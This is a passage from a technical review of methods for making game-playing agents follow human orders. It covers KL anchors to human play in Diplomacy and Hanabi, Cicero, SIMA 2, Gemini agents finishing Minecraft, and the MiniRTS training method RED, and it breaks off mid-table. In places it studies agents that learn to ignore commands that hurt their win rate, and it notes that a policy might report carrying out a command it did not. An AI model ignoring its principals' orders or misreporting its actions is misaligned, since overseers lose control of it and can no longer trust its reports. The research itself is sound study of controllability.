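An anchor like this makes the agent more human, but it does not yet let anyone give it an order. For that, the anchor has to change with the order. Suppose that in recorded strip games with the units side by side, people attacked 95% of the time when nobody had given an order and retreated 95% of the time after hearing "retreat". (Leave holding out of it.) Attacking is worth 2/3 more than retreating. With λ = 1, the anchored unit attacks 97% of the time without the order and 9% of the time with it, which is command-following. With λ = 0.1, it attacks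 98% of the time in spite of the order. It obeys more often than not when

λ · log(τ(obey)/τ(disobey)) > value given up by obeying

which here requires λ to be above 0.23. The designer can therefore choose how much the agent will sacrifice for an order, provided that the people in the recordings followed orders themselves. Behaviour cloning in MiniRTS relied on recordings of this kind.

### Stronger than imitation and just as human

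Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, applied the penalty to search in order to fix a weakness of behaviour cloning, which predicts human moves well but plays worse than the people it copies. One chess network, trained on about 10 million games between players rated 1900 to 1999, was hundreds of Elo points weaker than those players.

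In chess and Go, the researchers ran the same kind of tree search as AlphaGo Zero, with the imitation network supplying the move probabilities P. The constant c in the search rule serves the same purpose as λ, because a larger c keeps the search closer to P. With only 50 simulations per move, the chess program's accuracy at predicting the moves of players rated 1900 rose from 53.2% to 54.3%. In Go, accuracy on professional games rose from 57.8% to 58.5%. The programs with search also won more than 85% of their games against the imitation networks alone. Strong human players look ahead too, which is probably why a model that does so predicts their moves better. Wu, who also wrote KataGo, later added human-style settings to that program.

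The team's main test was Diplomacy, in which seven players fight over 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Everyone writes orders at the same time, and a unit can support another player's attack, so it is hard to make progress without allies. In the *no-press* version, players can communicate only through their moves. Tree search does not work when moves are simultaneous, so the researchers devised *piKL*, which repeatedly updates each player's anchored policy in response to the others' until the policies settle. With λ = 0.1, the program predicted human moves as well as pure imitation did. It also averaged 21% of the score against six copies of the imitation agent, when an equal share would have been 14%.

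### Diplodocus

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues then used piKL during self-play as well as during the game. Their agent, Diplodocus, lets λ vary from player to player. To predict the other players' moves, it draws λ from a range of values, some of which keep the predictions close to human habits. It chooses its own move with a λ near the bottom of that range, so that its play is stronger than the fairly human play it predicts from the others.

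The team entered two versions in a tournament with 62 people. Each game had six humans and one unidentified program. Diplodocus-High, trained with the stronger anchor, averaged 27% of the score, and Diplodocus-Low averaged 26%. They came first and third in the Elo ranking of the 43 participants who played at least five games. DORA, which learned by self-play without human data, averaged 13% and came 32nd, although its method had reached a superhuman level in a two-player version of Diplomacy. The standard errors were about four percentage points, so the results do not establish that Diplodocus is better than the best people, but its lead over DORA is unlikely to be due to chance.

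Starting from human play was not enough when the self-play that followed was unconstrained. An agent trained this way drifted away from human habits and, in a separate test against other programs, scored 15%, compared with 28% and 29% for the two versions of Diplodocus.

A later experiment with language models had a more encouraging result. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) had copies of GPT-3.5 negotiate over books, hats and balls, and repeatedly retrained the model on the conversations that scored above average, with no penalty for departing from human language. In the cooperative version, the model's average score with human partners rose from 4.6 to 11.6, though it began to fall before the tenth round of training. Most of the gain came from learning to follow the rules and reach valid agreements, and the researchers saw no sign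 of better negotiating tactics. An agent that starts with fluent English may not need such a penalty if training is short, whereas the drift in Diplomacy came with much longer training.

Bakhtin and colleagues also asked three expert players to review anonymised games. All three said they would most like to cooperate with one of the two Diplodocus agents. Their comments give less support to the idea that human-like agents are easy to direct. They suggest that players could understand the agent's plans but had trouble changing them. One expert considered Diplodocus-High the most human-like of the four programs tested, but he would least like to work with it because it seemed "very much in it for itself". Another said that it kept proposing the same alliance after the other player had declined.

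### Cicero and its messages

In the full game of Diplomacy, players negotiate in private before each turn. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes Cicero, which combined a planner based on piKL with a language model with 2.7 billion parameters.

The planner controls the messages through *intents*, which are lists of the orders that Cicero and the message's recipient are likely to give. For training, the researchers had another model label 12.9 million messages from human games with the orders that best matched each one, and the language model learned to write the message that went with a given label. During a game, the planner provides the label, which combines the move Cicero currently plans to play with whichever of the recipient's plausible moves would help Cicero most. If the plan is to enter Bulgaria with the recipient's support, the message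 might be "Could you support me into BUL in return?"

When the language model was given the plan, experts judged that 93% of its messages fitted the plan, compared with 83% when it was given the board but not the plan. Filters also removed messages that contradicted the plan or revealed too much. But the planner chose the intents, so the other players could influence Cicero only through their messages.

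Their messages affected it through the anchor. The imitation policy reads the conversation as well as the board, so a promise or a threat changes the moves it considers likely. Cicero predicts the others with the help of this anchor and then plays the move with the largest

u(a) + λ log τ(a)

where u(a) is the move's expected value against those predictions and λ is 0.003. Suppose a request makes a move a hundred times more likely under the anchor. The second term then rises by 0.003 × 4.6, or about 0.014, on a scale where winning the whole game is worth 1. A request by itself can therefore persuade Cicero to give up only a little over one per cent of the game. It has more influence if it changes what Cicero expects the other players to do.

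One published example shows both effects. Cicero, playing France, offered to end a fight with England, and the example compares three replies. In the first, England agreed to leave the English Channel if Cicero's fleet withdrew. Cicero predicted an 85% chance that England would retreat, pulled back its fleet as agreed and began moving its armies away from the coast. In the second, England was hostile, and Cicero attacked. In the third, England agreed but also asked Cicero to move its armies out of Kiel and Holland. Cicero withdrew the fleet but kept the armies on the coast, which would have been too exposed without them.

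People could get Cicero to cooperate in ways that suited both sides, but they could not talk it into a bad move. An agent trained only to win would treat an informative command in much the same way, though Cicero also leaned slightly towards what a human would do after the same conversation. It could not weigh longer bargains, such as a promise of help three turns later, because its planner used the conversation only to predict moves on the current turn.

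In 40 games in an online league in 2022, Cicero averaged 25.8% of the score, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran two dozen more games between Cicero and people, and concluded in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* that it won through strategy rather than conversation and was still poor at persuasion and deception.

### Instructions as the anchor

Diplomacy has a large archive of human games, but many other games lack one. Hu and Sadigh's method, InstructRL, works without one. A person describes in writing how the agent should play, and a language model turns the description into an anchor by judging which moves fit it.

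In the game with Alice and Bob, the instruction was "I should select the same number as my partner", and a small language model supplied the probabilities for Bob's moves. All ten training runs ended with the natural code, including the rule that Bob stops when Alice repeats herself. Bob learned that rule from the reward, because the instruction did not mention it and the language model could not have inferred it.

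The researchers then turned to Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. Together they try to play each of five colours in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. A player can spend a token to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or of one rank. Three wrong plays end the game with a score of zero. Experienced players often agree that a colour hint means "play this card" and a rank hint means "save it", though the reverse works equally well.

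Hu and Sadigh wrote one instruction for each convention. The colour version told the agent to play the cards that its partner had identified by colour, and said that after any other action it might give a colour hint itself. The rank version swapped the two words. For every combination of the partner's last action and a possible reply, they asked GPT-3.5 whether the agent should make that reply. A "yes" counted as 1 and a "no" as 0, and a standard formula turned these numbers into probabilities p, which made an approved reply e, or about 2.7, times as likely as a rejected one. During training, the agent chose the move with the largest

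Q(a) + λ log p(a)

The weight λ started at 0.15 and was halved several times, to about 0.01. Since log p differs by exactly 1 between approved and rejected replies, the instruction could never outweigh a difference of more than 0.15 points in expected score, so it acted as a tie-breaker. That was enough because the two conventions are worth almost the same, and an agent that slightly favours one early in training will learn to play it well.

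The agents came to rely mainly on the type of hint their instructions named, and their scores barely fell. Playing with copies of themselves, they averaged 23.8 points with the colour instruction and 23.9 with the rank instruction, compared with 24.0 for an agent trained without either. A few mistakes in the anchor also made little difference. A simpler wording led GPT-3.5 to answer about 3% of the questions wrongly, but the resulting agents were nearly identical. Performance began to fall only when the researchers deliberately reversed more than 10 to 15% of the answers.

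Ten people then played one game with each of three agents:

| Partner | Average score | Games lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent trained without an instruction | 9.8 | 5 of 10 |
| Instructed agent, person not shown the instruction | 7.8 | 6 of 10 |
| Instructed agent, person shown the instruction | 18.7 | 1 of 10 |

The first two rows differ by less than the margin of error, so training on an instruction did not by itself make the agent a better partner. People did much better once they knew which convention the agent followed. Hu and Sadigh did not try describing the uninstructed agent's habits to people, which might also have helped, although this agent mixed both kinds of hint and would have been harder to describe.

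With InstructRL, the instruction also has to come before training, so a person cannot change the convention halfway through a game. When the researchers added the language model's preferences to a finished agent, its score with the colour-instructed partner rose only from 21.9 to 22.0, and its play with copies of itself got worse.

### Choosing among equally good strategies

Leal (2026), in *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, measured how precisely an anchor can select a strategy in games small enough to solve exactly, including Kuhn poker, which has three cards and a single bet. One player can bluff with the lowest card anywhere from never to a third of the time and do equally well against a perfect opponent, as long as the rest of the strategy is adjusted to match. When the anchor gave all moves equal probability, self-play settled on bluffing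 about 18% of the time.

Leal then started the anchor at a chosen bluffing rate and updated it towards the agent's current policy during training. On average, the agent ended within about 0.006 of the requested rate, and it remained almost impossible to exploit. The method was less reliable in one of the other games, where a request for 0.32 produced 0.19. Anchors that were not good strategies themselves caused a larger problem. When Leal mixed random play into the anchor and kept it fixed, the agent still moved in the requested direction, but a perfect opponent could now exploit it.

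Chirra and colleagues applied the idea to Hanabi conventions that people use. They gave language models a written guide to these conventions and asked them to write a complete Hanabi program, then improve it by playing it against itself. The programs cooperated better with a bot that follows the same guide than earlier self-play agents did, but scored lower with copies of themselves. The researchers therefore used the programs as anchors for reinforcement learning. The resulting agents played about as well with copies of themselves as the best earlier agents did, and played better than any of them with both the rule-following bot and bots trained on human games. The guide is a more detailed instruction than "play cards hinted by colour", and the language model does not have to judge every move because it has already written the rules as code. Chirra and colleagues did not test the agents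 with live human partners.

Developers also keep agents close to human behavior in settings other than board and card games. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) describes driving agents that trained for 20 billion steps of self-play, with a penalty for departing from a policy trained to imitate human driving.

### Whether the anchor holds the agent back

One objection is that an agent tied to human play cannot play better than people already do. AlphaGo Zero became stronger than the versions of AlphaGo that had learned from human games, and keeping it close to human play might have prevented that.

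The formula for the anchored policy allows more freedom than the objection supposes. Any move that people make occasionally can become the agent's favourite if it is valuable enough. Jacob and colleagues measured the effect in Diplomacy by playing one anchored agent against six imitation agents at different values of λ:

| λ | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 21.1% |
| 0.01 | 44.2% |
| 0.001 | 52.7% |
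| 0.0001 | 49.7% |
| 0.00001 | 46.9% |
| 0 (no anchor) | 46.5% |

The agent plays better with a weak anchor to human play than with none, although a strong anchor limits it. At λ = 0.001, an advantage of one hundredth of the total score multiplies the odds of the agent choosing a move by about 22,000, so human habits affect its choice only when moves are nearly equal in value. They help in those cases because the other players have human habits too.

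The team found a similar pattern in Hanabi, where scores run up to 25 and λ is correspondingly larger. In these games, both players searched with the same anchor:

| λ | Average score | Human moves predicted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (no anchor) | 20.2 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 23.1 | 56% |
| 1 | 22.6 | 60% |
| 2 | 21.6 | 62% |
| Imitation alone | 8.8 | 64% |

The human games in the training data averaged 15.9 points. At λ = 2, the agent scored almost six points more while predicting human moves nearly as well as the imitation policy. Much of the improvement came from avoiding blunders, and the agent kept using the human signals.

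These results are weaker evidence than they appear. Even with λ at 0, the Diplomacy agent chose from at most 30 moves generated by the imitation network, and it evaluated positions with a network trained on human games. No agent in the table could therefore play a strong move that no person would consider. Jacob and colleagues also compared their chess and Go programs with imitation networks rather than with AlphaZero, so the objection may well be right about the highest level of play in those games. Diplodocus could depart further from human play because its candidate moves came from self-play. One of the experts noted that Diplodocus-Low sometimes made moves that were stronger than a person's and that he would not expect a person to make.

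For someone who wants to give orders, the limit on requests matters more than the limit on strength. A human anchor helps most with requests that people already make and carry out. If nobody in the records ever spared a weak opponent when asked, τ for that response is close to zero, and the agent will hardly ever spare one unless that is also the winning move. A written instruction can make up for the missing examples, but InstructRL's weight of 0.15 would be far too small to make a unit in the strip game give up two thirds of a point. A designer could raise the weight until the unit retreated, but would then have to accept all the lost games that the order causes.

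## The view that a language model should take the instructions

Style parameters and anchors work for requests that someone prepared for before training. But a player in the strip game might type "Go easy on her, it's her first game". To act on that, a program has to infer that "her" means the opponent, that beginners dislike losing at once, and that its unit should therefore hold back for a while. A program learns none of this from self-play, but a language model has been trained on a lot of text about beginners. On this view, which builds on Leike's point about knowledge, a model trained on human text should interpret the request. It can then play the game itself or direct a policy trained to play it.

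### Two designs

In the first design, the language model M plays. At each step it receives the request c and the recent observations o, and writes text that contains an action:

a = M(c, o)

In the strip game, the language model would read the request and a description of the board, then write "retreat", which ordinary software would turn into a move. A general language model may play badly, so developers usually train it further on the game.

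The second design divides the work. Every k turns, the language model reads the request and a description of the position s, and picks a command g from a list. A smaller policy then chooses the moves until the next command:

g = M(c, s), a ~ π(a | s, g)

Suppose the list contains "attack" and "retreat", and k is 4. On turn 8 the units are side by side. The model picks "retreat", and the policy moves its unit away and keeps it at a distance until turn 12, when the model chooses again. If the beginner has had a reasonable game by then, the model can pick "attack".

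The language model does not have to play the game well, and the policy needs no information about beginners. But the policy must already respond to g, so it still has to be trained with a control signal.

### From templates to human wording

Before language models could play such games themselves, researchers used them to interpret instructions for agents trained by reinforcement learning. Hill, Mokrá and colleagues (2020), in *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text*, trained agents in a simulated room with a bed, a tray and three movable objects. In each training episode, the simulator filled in a template to make a command such as "Put a mug on the tray". The agent received a reward of 1 if it put the right object in the right place, and 0 otherwise. Some agents processed the command with BERT, a language model that turns each word into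 a list of numbers that depends on the rest of the sentence. BERT's weights stayed fixed while reinforcement learning trained the rest of the network.

The researchers then collected instructions from people. They showed each person a red object and a white one, and asked them to tell somebody, without mentioning the colours, to put the red object on the white one. The answers, which included "Keep the cup in atub", used 180 different words, compared with 19 in the templates. The agents had not trained on any of these answers.

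| How the agent reads the command | Template | Both nouns replaced by synonyms | Human wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole words, learned from scratch | 99% | 3% | 36% |
| Pieces of words, learned from scratch, with typing errors in training | 97% | 13% | 56% |
| BERT | 99% | 47% | 43% |
| BERT, with typing errors in training | 98% | 70% | 70% |

Putting objects down at random would succeed 17% of the time. Five people who tried to carry out the human orders succeeded about 69% of the time, and some of their failures were due to ambiguous orders. The best agent was therefore probably close to the highest success rate possible.

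BERT helped most with synonyms, which an agent trained only on templates cannot understand. On the human orders, training with typing errors mattered as much as BERT. Without that training, the BERT agent in the table did worse than an agent that had learned to read from scratch but had trained with errors. So some of what made human wording difficult had little to do with knowledge of the world.

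### Learning from people in a playhouse

A programmer can easily write code that checks whether a mug is on a tray, but would find it hard to check whether someone has put a cup "near you". In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the Interactive Agents Team (2022) at DeepMind had people judge whether such requests had been carried out. The team first recorded pairs of people in a simulated playhouse, where one gave orders or asked questions and the other responded. An agent learned to imitate the person who responded. People then gave orders to the agent, and raters watched the recordings and marked where it made progress and where something went wrong. They made about 5.1 million marks in 365,000 episodes.

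A network learned from these marks to assign a utility U to the episode up to each moment. Training used the preference model of Christiano and colleagues, but compared two moments in one episode instead of two separate clips. If a rater had marked progress between them, training raised U for the later moment relative to the earlier one. The agent's reward at each step was the change in utility, U(t + 1) − U(t). If picking up the right cup raises U from 0 to 0.4 and putting it in the right place raises it to 1, the agent receives rewards of 0.4 and then 0.6. These rewards change which policy is best because U does not return to 0 at the end of the episode, whereas Ng, Harada and Russell proved that the similar bonuses they studied leave the best policy unchanged.

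People then gave the agent live instructions and questions for five minutes at a time. The agent trained with both imitation and reinforcement learning succeeded 89% of the time, about 92% of the human success rate, and did significantly better than the agent trained by imitation alone. Google DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) reports separate results for building towers. The imitation agent succeeded 28% of the time. One round of feedback and reinforcement learning raised this to 57%, and a second raised it to 72%, compared with 61% for people.

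The Interactive Agents Team also trained agents with rewards written in code for six simple tasks. These agents did well on the six tasks but poorly on requests that people made up. This supports the claim that agents learn too little about what people mean from a scripted reward. It is weaker evidence for using a pretrained language model, because the 2022 agents did not start from a large one. They learned from people in the playhouse, and the project collected more than 25 years of interaction. The team suggested large pretrained models as a next step that might greatly reduce the data needed.

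### SIMA 2

Google DeepMind adopted a language model in SIMA, its project to build agents that follow instructions in many 3D video games. The agents see only the screen and use a virtual keyboard and mouse. The first version, from March 2024, could follow short orders such as "climb the ladder", but its vocabulary was limited to the words in its gameplay recordings and it could not reply. SIMA 2, from November 2025, is a small version of the language model Gemini with further training on games.

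*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes how the agent learned to play. Most of the game data came from people. Some players described their recordings afterwards, and others worked in pairs, with one giving live instructions and the other at the controls. The team also had a larger Gemini model add reasoning and dialogue to a small set of good recordings, so that SIMA 2 would learn to connect conversation with key presses. They mixed in ordinary Gemini training data, which helped the agent keep its general abilities.

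SIMA 2 was then trained by reinforcement learning on tasks that each consisted of a saved game, an instruction and a program that checked whether the agent had carried out the instruction. Some tasks had extra rewards to make the agent easier to control. SIMA 2 therefore earned its reward for following instructions, not for winning the game.

SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind’s SIMA 2 agent learns to think and act* (2025) reports SIMA 2's overall success rate as 65%, compared with 31% for the first version and 71% for people. The comparison with people is rough, because some tasks had time limits as short as three seconds and people often ran out of time. SIMA 2 was close to human level at using objects and machines, but further behind at fighting and gathering resources.

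The SIMA Team also tested Gemini without the game training. The small model completed 3.2% of tasks and a larger one 7.0%, even after considerable work on the prompts, so knowledge of language and people was not enough to play the games well. The game training also lowered SIMA 2's scores relative to the original model, by 8% on a coding test, 15% on mathematics and 20% on science.

SIMA 2's gains from Gemini are clearest in requests that nobody had prepared it for. When told to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it went to the red one. It followed orders in French and Mandarin, although all its game instructions had been in English. It also chopped down a tree when a user sent pictures of an axe and a tree.

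The team also tried SIMA 2 in two games it had not trained on, Minecraft and the Viking survival game ASKA. In each game, its success rate was more than ten percentage points higher than the first version's. In Minecraft, it completed at least some tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while the first version did so in two, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider. The tasks are also hard for newcomers. People who had never played these games completed about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample from ASKA on their first attempts.

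SIMA 2 then improved at ASKA without further human demonstrations. One Gemini model can suggest tasks, while another scores videos of the agent's attempts from 0 to 100. The agent trains on the scored attempts. On a fixed set of tasks, it passed fewer than a quarter at first and eventually passed them all, with a higher average score than experienced players. However, the model that supplied the reward also gave the final scores, so the agent may partly have learned what that model scores highly. In a better test, people told an agent trained on self-generated tasks how to progress through the game. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

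### Language models as directors

The same team tried the second design, with a larger Gemini model directing SIMA 2. Every k steps, the larger model received the recent video and wrote an instruction for SIMA 2 and a summary for its own next turn. In one demonstration, a user began with "From now on, do the opposite of what I tell you". The agent then went left when told to go right and stayed on the ground when told to jump. This is a single demonstration with no success rate, but an order that changes the meaning of every later order would be hard to express with a style parameter.

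SIMA 2 had learned mainly from people, whereas in *Select-to-Act*, Zhang, Koziak and Guo (2026) trained both levels of their agent by reinforcement learning. The agent plays a small grid game in which it fights monsters and has a document of tips on how to win. Every ten moves, a selector compares each sentence of the document with the current position and passes the most relevant one to an executor, which chooses the moves. With one monster and simple wording, the agent won 99% of its games. With two monsters, more natural wording and the sentences in random order, it won 29%, compared with 24% for the best earlier methods and 83% for a planner with a perfect simulator of the game.

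Zhang and colleagues found that changing the sentence on every move made the agent perform worse, while changing it every five to twenty moves worked about equally well across that range. A director therefore does not need to give a new instruction for every action. But the language model does little of the directing in this system, because it only converts the sentences into numbers, and a separate network learns which sentence to choose. The sentences are also advice on how to win, so the experiment does not test whether the executor would follow an instruction that hurt its chances.

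*Adaptive Command* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lets people discuss strategy aloud with a language model while playing StarCraft II. A player might say "I want to play a sky army style", and the model would suggest suitable flying units. If the player agrees, the system adjusts a behaviour tree, a set of hand-written rules that controls the units. Players can still use the mouse and keyboard.

Twelve people each played three games with the system and three without it against a strong built-in opponent. The four novices won none of their 12 games alone and 42% with help. Intermediate players won 58% alone and 75% with help, and experts won every game either way. The researchers rated how well the system followed instructions on a scale from 1 to 5, and it averaged 4.1 with novices, 4.4 with intermediate players and 2.8 with experts. One likely reason for the lower score with experts is that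 they asked for things too complicated for the rules to carry out.

Adaptive Command is good evidence that a language model can turn speech into changes of plan during a game. It is much weaker evidence that a trained policy can be steered, because its hand-written rules do what their settings specify and have no learned preference for winning. Ma and colleagues plan to combine language models with reinforcement learning, partly because they expect the rules to limit the system's strength.

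### Finishing Minecraft from one instruction

A language model can also write the rules itself. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, gave four copies of a general coding agent a single paragraph about the game, with instructions to defeat the Ender Dragon, the final enemy, by any means the survival rules allowed and to decide how to share the work. Each agent controlled a character by writing a short program, running it and reading the text that came back. A standard software library handled basic actions such as walking and digging, but the agents had to work out what to do.

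The agents wrote 2,783 programs, died 605 times, and killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes. The model usage cost about $520 at list prices. One agent found the underground fortress that leads to the dragon by throwing two magical eyes from different places and calculating where their paths crossed. The dragon then killed members of the team 69 times. About 21 hours into the run, an agent realised that crystals on top of tall pillars kept restoring the dragon's health, and the team spent nearly five hours destroying the crystals.

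This is impressive evidence that an agent can accept a goal stated in words. The researchers did not train the agents on a reward for killing the dragon or write a plan for them, and the agents kept working towards the goal for more than a day despite hundreds of failures. The agents had some advantages over human players. The library gave them information about blocks hidden behind rock and about the dragon's internal state, the difficulty was set to Easy, and Gemini already had a lot of knowledge about Minecraft. This was a single run, so the success rate is unknown.

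Killing the dragon is also the usual way to finish Minecraft. An agent told only to "play Minecraft well" might have done much the same, so the run does not show how much of the behaviour depended on the instruction. A better test would give identical agents a different goal, such as building a village and leaving the dragon alone.

The run also did not test whether people could redirect the agents during play. The researchers could pause or stop the agents but had no reason to, and no person gave them a new order, such as to give up on the dragon after 20 hours or to spare it when it was nearly dead. The agents did respond to messages from each other. Ten minutes into the game, one proposed a division of labour, another answered with a different plan, and a third replied "Copy that!" Later, an agent drowned while carrying all twelve eyes needed to reach the dragon, and a teammate recovered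 the eyes after two others sent it the location and the deadline. But every message served the goal the agents already had.

Even an agent that followed instructions would have been slow to change course, because chat messages reached it only with the output of its next program. Four players ran 2,783 programs in just over 27 hours, an average of one per player every 2 minutes and 20 seconds. A person who wanted to call off an attack in Minecraft might therefore have had to wait until it was over. Sony's Horizon agent, by comparison, typically switched weapons within a second of a new request.

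### Speed and strength

OpenAI Five chose about seven actions a second, which is demanding for a large language model. The SIMA Team used one of the smaller Gemini models for this reason and limited how much past input it received. In NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, the game researcher Julian Togelius calls playing in real time from the screen alone "hard mode".

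Speed is a serious problem for a large model that has to choose every keypress, but much less of one for a model that only directs a policy. In the football system LCDSP, for example, the language module only sets the style parameters, and the policy controls the players. The Minecraft agents avoided the delay in a different way, by writing programs that ran without them, including one that kept a character afloat in water.

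It is less clear whether a language model can match a specialist agent's playing strength. Google DeepMind (2024) wrote of the first SIMA that the work "isn't about achieving high game scores", and the tests of SIMA 2 mostly involve tasks such as gathering wood or opening a menu. The Minecraft team of four players took 27 hours to finish the game, or about 109 player-hours. A typical person takes 45 hours, and the record for a random world is under seven minutes. None of these experiments pitted a language model against an agent such as AlphaStar, so they do not establish how much playing strength a developer would give up by using a language model.

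The second design could avoid much of this loss, since a strong policy would still make the moves. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar division of work in the strategy game MicroRTS. Its director is a statistical program that learns which commands win against which opponents, not a language model. The system won 97% of its games against one unfamiliar opponent and 34% against another, while an ordinary agent with the same training budget won 55% and 1%. Taking commands therefore need not make an agent weaker, at least when the commands are chosen to win.

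### Whether this is still a self-play agent

SIMA 2 learned from human text, human play and rewards for following instructions, so its success does not show that an agent trained by self-play, such as AlphaZero or OpenAI Five, can be steered. This hardly matters if the aim is to build a game companion that understands people, but it matters a great deal to a developer who already has a strong self-play agent and wants to keep it.

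Only the second design is relevant to that developer, and it depends on how the policy can respond to commands. The MicroRTS policy was trained partly by self-play, with a separate target for how often it should carry out each of 16 commands. Leenders and colleagues compared games that began identically, with and without a given command. An order to build heavy units raised their share of new troops from zero to 100%, and an order to grow the economy more than doubled the number of new workers.

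Two of the five commands they tested this way had no measurable effect. During training, the policy had met the criteria for "offense" 79% of the time, but its army took up almost the same position with or without that command. The command to harass the enemy with workers did not send more of them into enemy territory. A language model could therefore translate a request to attack into the right command and receive a report of success, even though the policy was only doing what it would have done anyway.

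## What agents do when an instruction would lose the game

An order is a real test of obedience only when following it makes defeat more likely. Some of the requests described so far did this, such as the one that made Capobianco and colleagues' Horizon agent fight hand to hand. Researchers have tested orders that clearly hurt the agent's chances of winning most thoroughly in MiniRTS, a small real-time strategy game.

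A MiniRTS player collects resources, builds an army, and wins by destroying the enemy's units or its base. The seven unit types beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors. An order such as "build an archer" can therefore help the player or lose it the game, depending on what the enemy has built, which the player may not know because it sees only part of the map.

### Recordings of people following orders

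In *Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions*, Hu, Yarats and colleagues (2019) recorded 5,392 games in which two people played as a team against a scripted opponent. The instructor typed orders but could not control the units. The executor controlled the units, and their job was to carry out the orders rather than to try to win. The recordings therefore show how people follow orders, including poor ones.

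An average game lasted 16 minutes and contained 14 instructions, each taking about seven actions to carry out. Two thirds of the 76,045 instructions were unique. They included "Send all but 1 peasant to mine" and "If attacked retreat south".

Hu and colleagues used behaviour cloning to train one network to write instructions and another to carry them out. The pair won 57.9% of their games and lost 30.5% against a network that imitated the same players without using instructions, so planning in words made the agent stronger. But the instructor network was trained to imitate human players, so the experiment did not include instructions chosen to lose the game.

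### Learning to win under orders

In *Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Wang and Wu used these recordings to train an agent that would play to win but still obey an order that hurt its chances. Neither usual method was enough. Reinforcement learning needs a reward for obedience, and it is hard to write a program that checks whether a player has carried out a command such as "attack". Behaviour cloning needs no such reward, but it copies the executors' mistakes, such as attacking a healthy unit when another is nearly dead.

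Their solution was to reward the agent for winning and limit how far it could depart from the recorded executors. In its practical form, the problem is to find the policy π that maximises

E[Σ r(s, a)], with each action a drawn from π(a | o, no command)

subject to

E_D[−log π(a | o, c)] ≤ δ

Here o is what the agent observes, r is the game reward and D is the set of recordings. The second line averages over the recorded moves, each paired with the command c that the executor received. The quantity on the left is small when the policy gives high probability to what the person did.

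Take again the recorded strip games in which people obeyed "retreat" 95% of the time. A policy that retreats with probability p on that order has a loss of

−0.95 log p − 0.05 log(1 − p)

The imitation loss is 0.20 if the unit retreats as often as people did, and 2.85 if it retreats only 5% of the time. If δ, the limit on this loss, is 10% above the minimum, the unit must retreat at least about 90% of the time when told to, although each retreat gives up two thirds of a point. In MiniRTS, Xu and colleagues also allowed the loss to rise by at most 10% above that of pure imitation. However, their limit applies to the average over all the recordings, so an agent could disobey a rare kind of order and still stay within the limit.

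The first line contains no commands because an agent that never sees commands during reinforcement learning gains nothing by learning to ignore them. The researchers also tried giving the agent commands at this stage, either random ones or ones from a network that imitated the human instructors. Many of these commands were bad, so the agent could win more often by disregarding them. Both versions ended up winning about as often with random commands as with none. The proof about win-only agents predicts this pressure to ignore commands, and here it was strong enough to undo much of what the agent had learned from people.

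The training method, REinforced demonstration Distillation (RED), starts from an imitation policy and alternates between two phases. In the first, the agent learns to win through reinforcement learning, playing without commands. In the second, it returns to behaviour cloning on equal amounts of human play with commands, to restore its obedience, and its own winning games without commands, to preserve what it has learned about winning.

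RED could have ended up playing strongly without orders but like a mediocre human with them. Xu and colleagues built an agent like that for comparison, with a separate network for each case. RED did better under orders, probably because its single network could use skills from the first phase in the second. It differed most from the human executors on orders to attack or defend, which leave many decisions open, and hardly at all on orders to mine or stop.

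### When losing is a sign of obedience

The researchers then played 1,200 test games under each kind of command and repeated the tests with three training runs. The optimal commands came from a script that could see the whole game and ordered units that beat the enemy's army. The deliberately bad commands were for units that would lose to it.

| Commands | RED | Trained only to win after imitation | Separate networks |
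| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal | 92.6% | 89.3% | 78.7% |
| None | 57.8% | 57.5% | 57.5% |
| Random | 29.8% | 53.3% | 12.3% |
| From a network imitating human instructors | 11.0% | 43.6% | 7.8% |
| Deliberately bad | 0.9% | 15.9% | 0.2% |

RED won fewer than one game in a hundred under the bad commands. This is evidence that the agent followed them. An agent that builds the wrong army on request should lose, so one that keeps winning has probably ignored the request.

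The agent must have been using the content of its orders, because it won 92.6% of its games when the orders were good (top row), far more than it won without orders. A low win rate alone would not show this, since an agent confused by commands would also lose.

Xu and colleagues call the win-only agent "command-ignorant", which overstates the result. An agent that ignored commands would win about 57.5% of the time whatever commands it received, but this agent's win rate rose 32 points with optimal commands and fell 42 points with bad ones. It was less obedient than RED, most clearly with random commands, which lowered its win rate by only four points and RED's by 28.

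The win-only agent had also first been trained to imitate human executors, and its later training contained no commands. Because the network received "no command" as a list of zeros, the later training probably did little to change the connections that process commands. An agent trained from the start to win, with no human recordings, would not have learned to follow commands in the first place.

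A direct test of building orders gave similar results. The researchers ordered each agent to build a particular unit at the start of a game and gave it 30 steps to do so. RED succeeded between 89% and 99% of the time, depending on the unit, and the win-only agent between 82% and 99%. A third agent, which also earned a bonus learned from the recordings, built spearmen 83% of the time but archers only 2%, whereas the win-only agent built archers 86% of the time. The third agent may have tended to build spearmen regardless of its orders, so its success with them is weak evidence of obedience.

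In the fourth row of the main table, commands modelled on those of human instructors reduced RED's win rate from 57.8% to 11.0%, a larger drop than random commands caused. The modelled commands may be worse than real people's, and the people in the recordings faced weaker opponents. Still, an agent that does whatever an ordinary player says may lose many games it would have won alone.

### Garbled orders and human judges

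Xu and colleagues also damaged the wording of the optimal commands to see how much of it the agents used.

| Change to the optimal command | RED | Trained only to win after imitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
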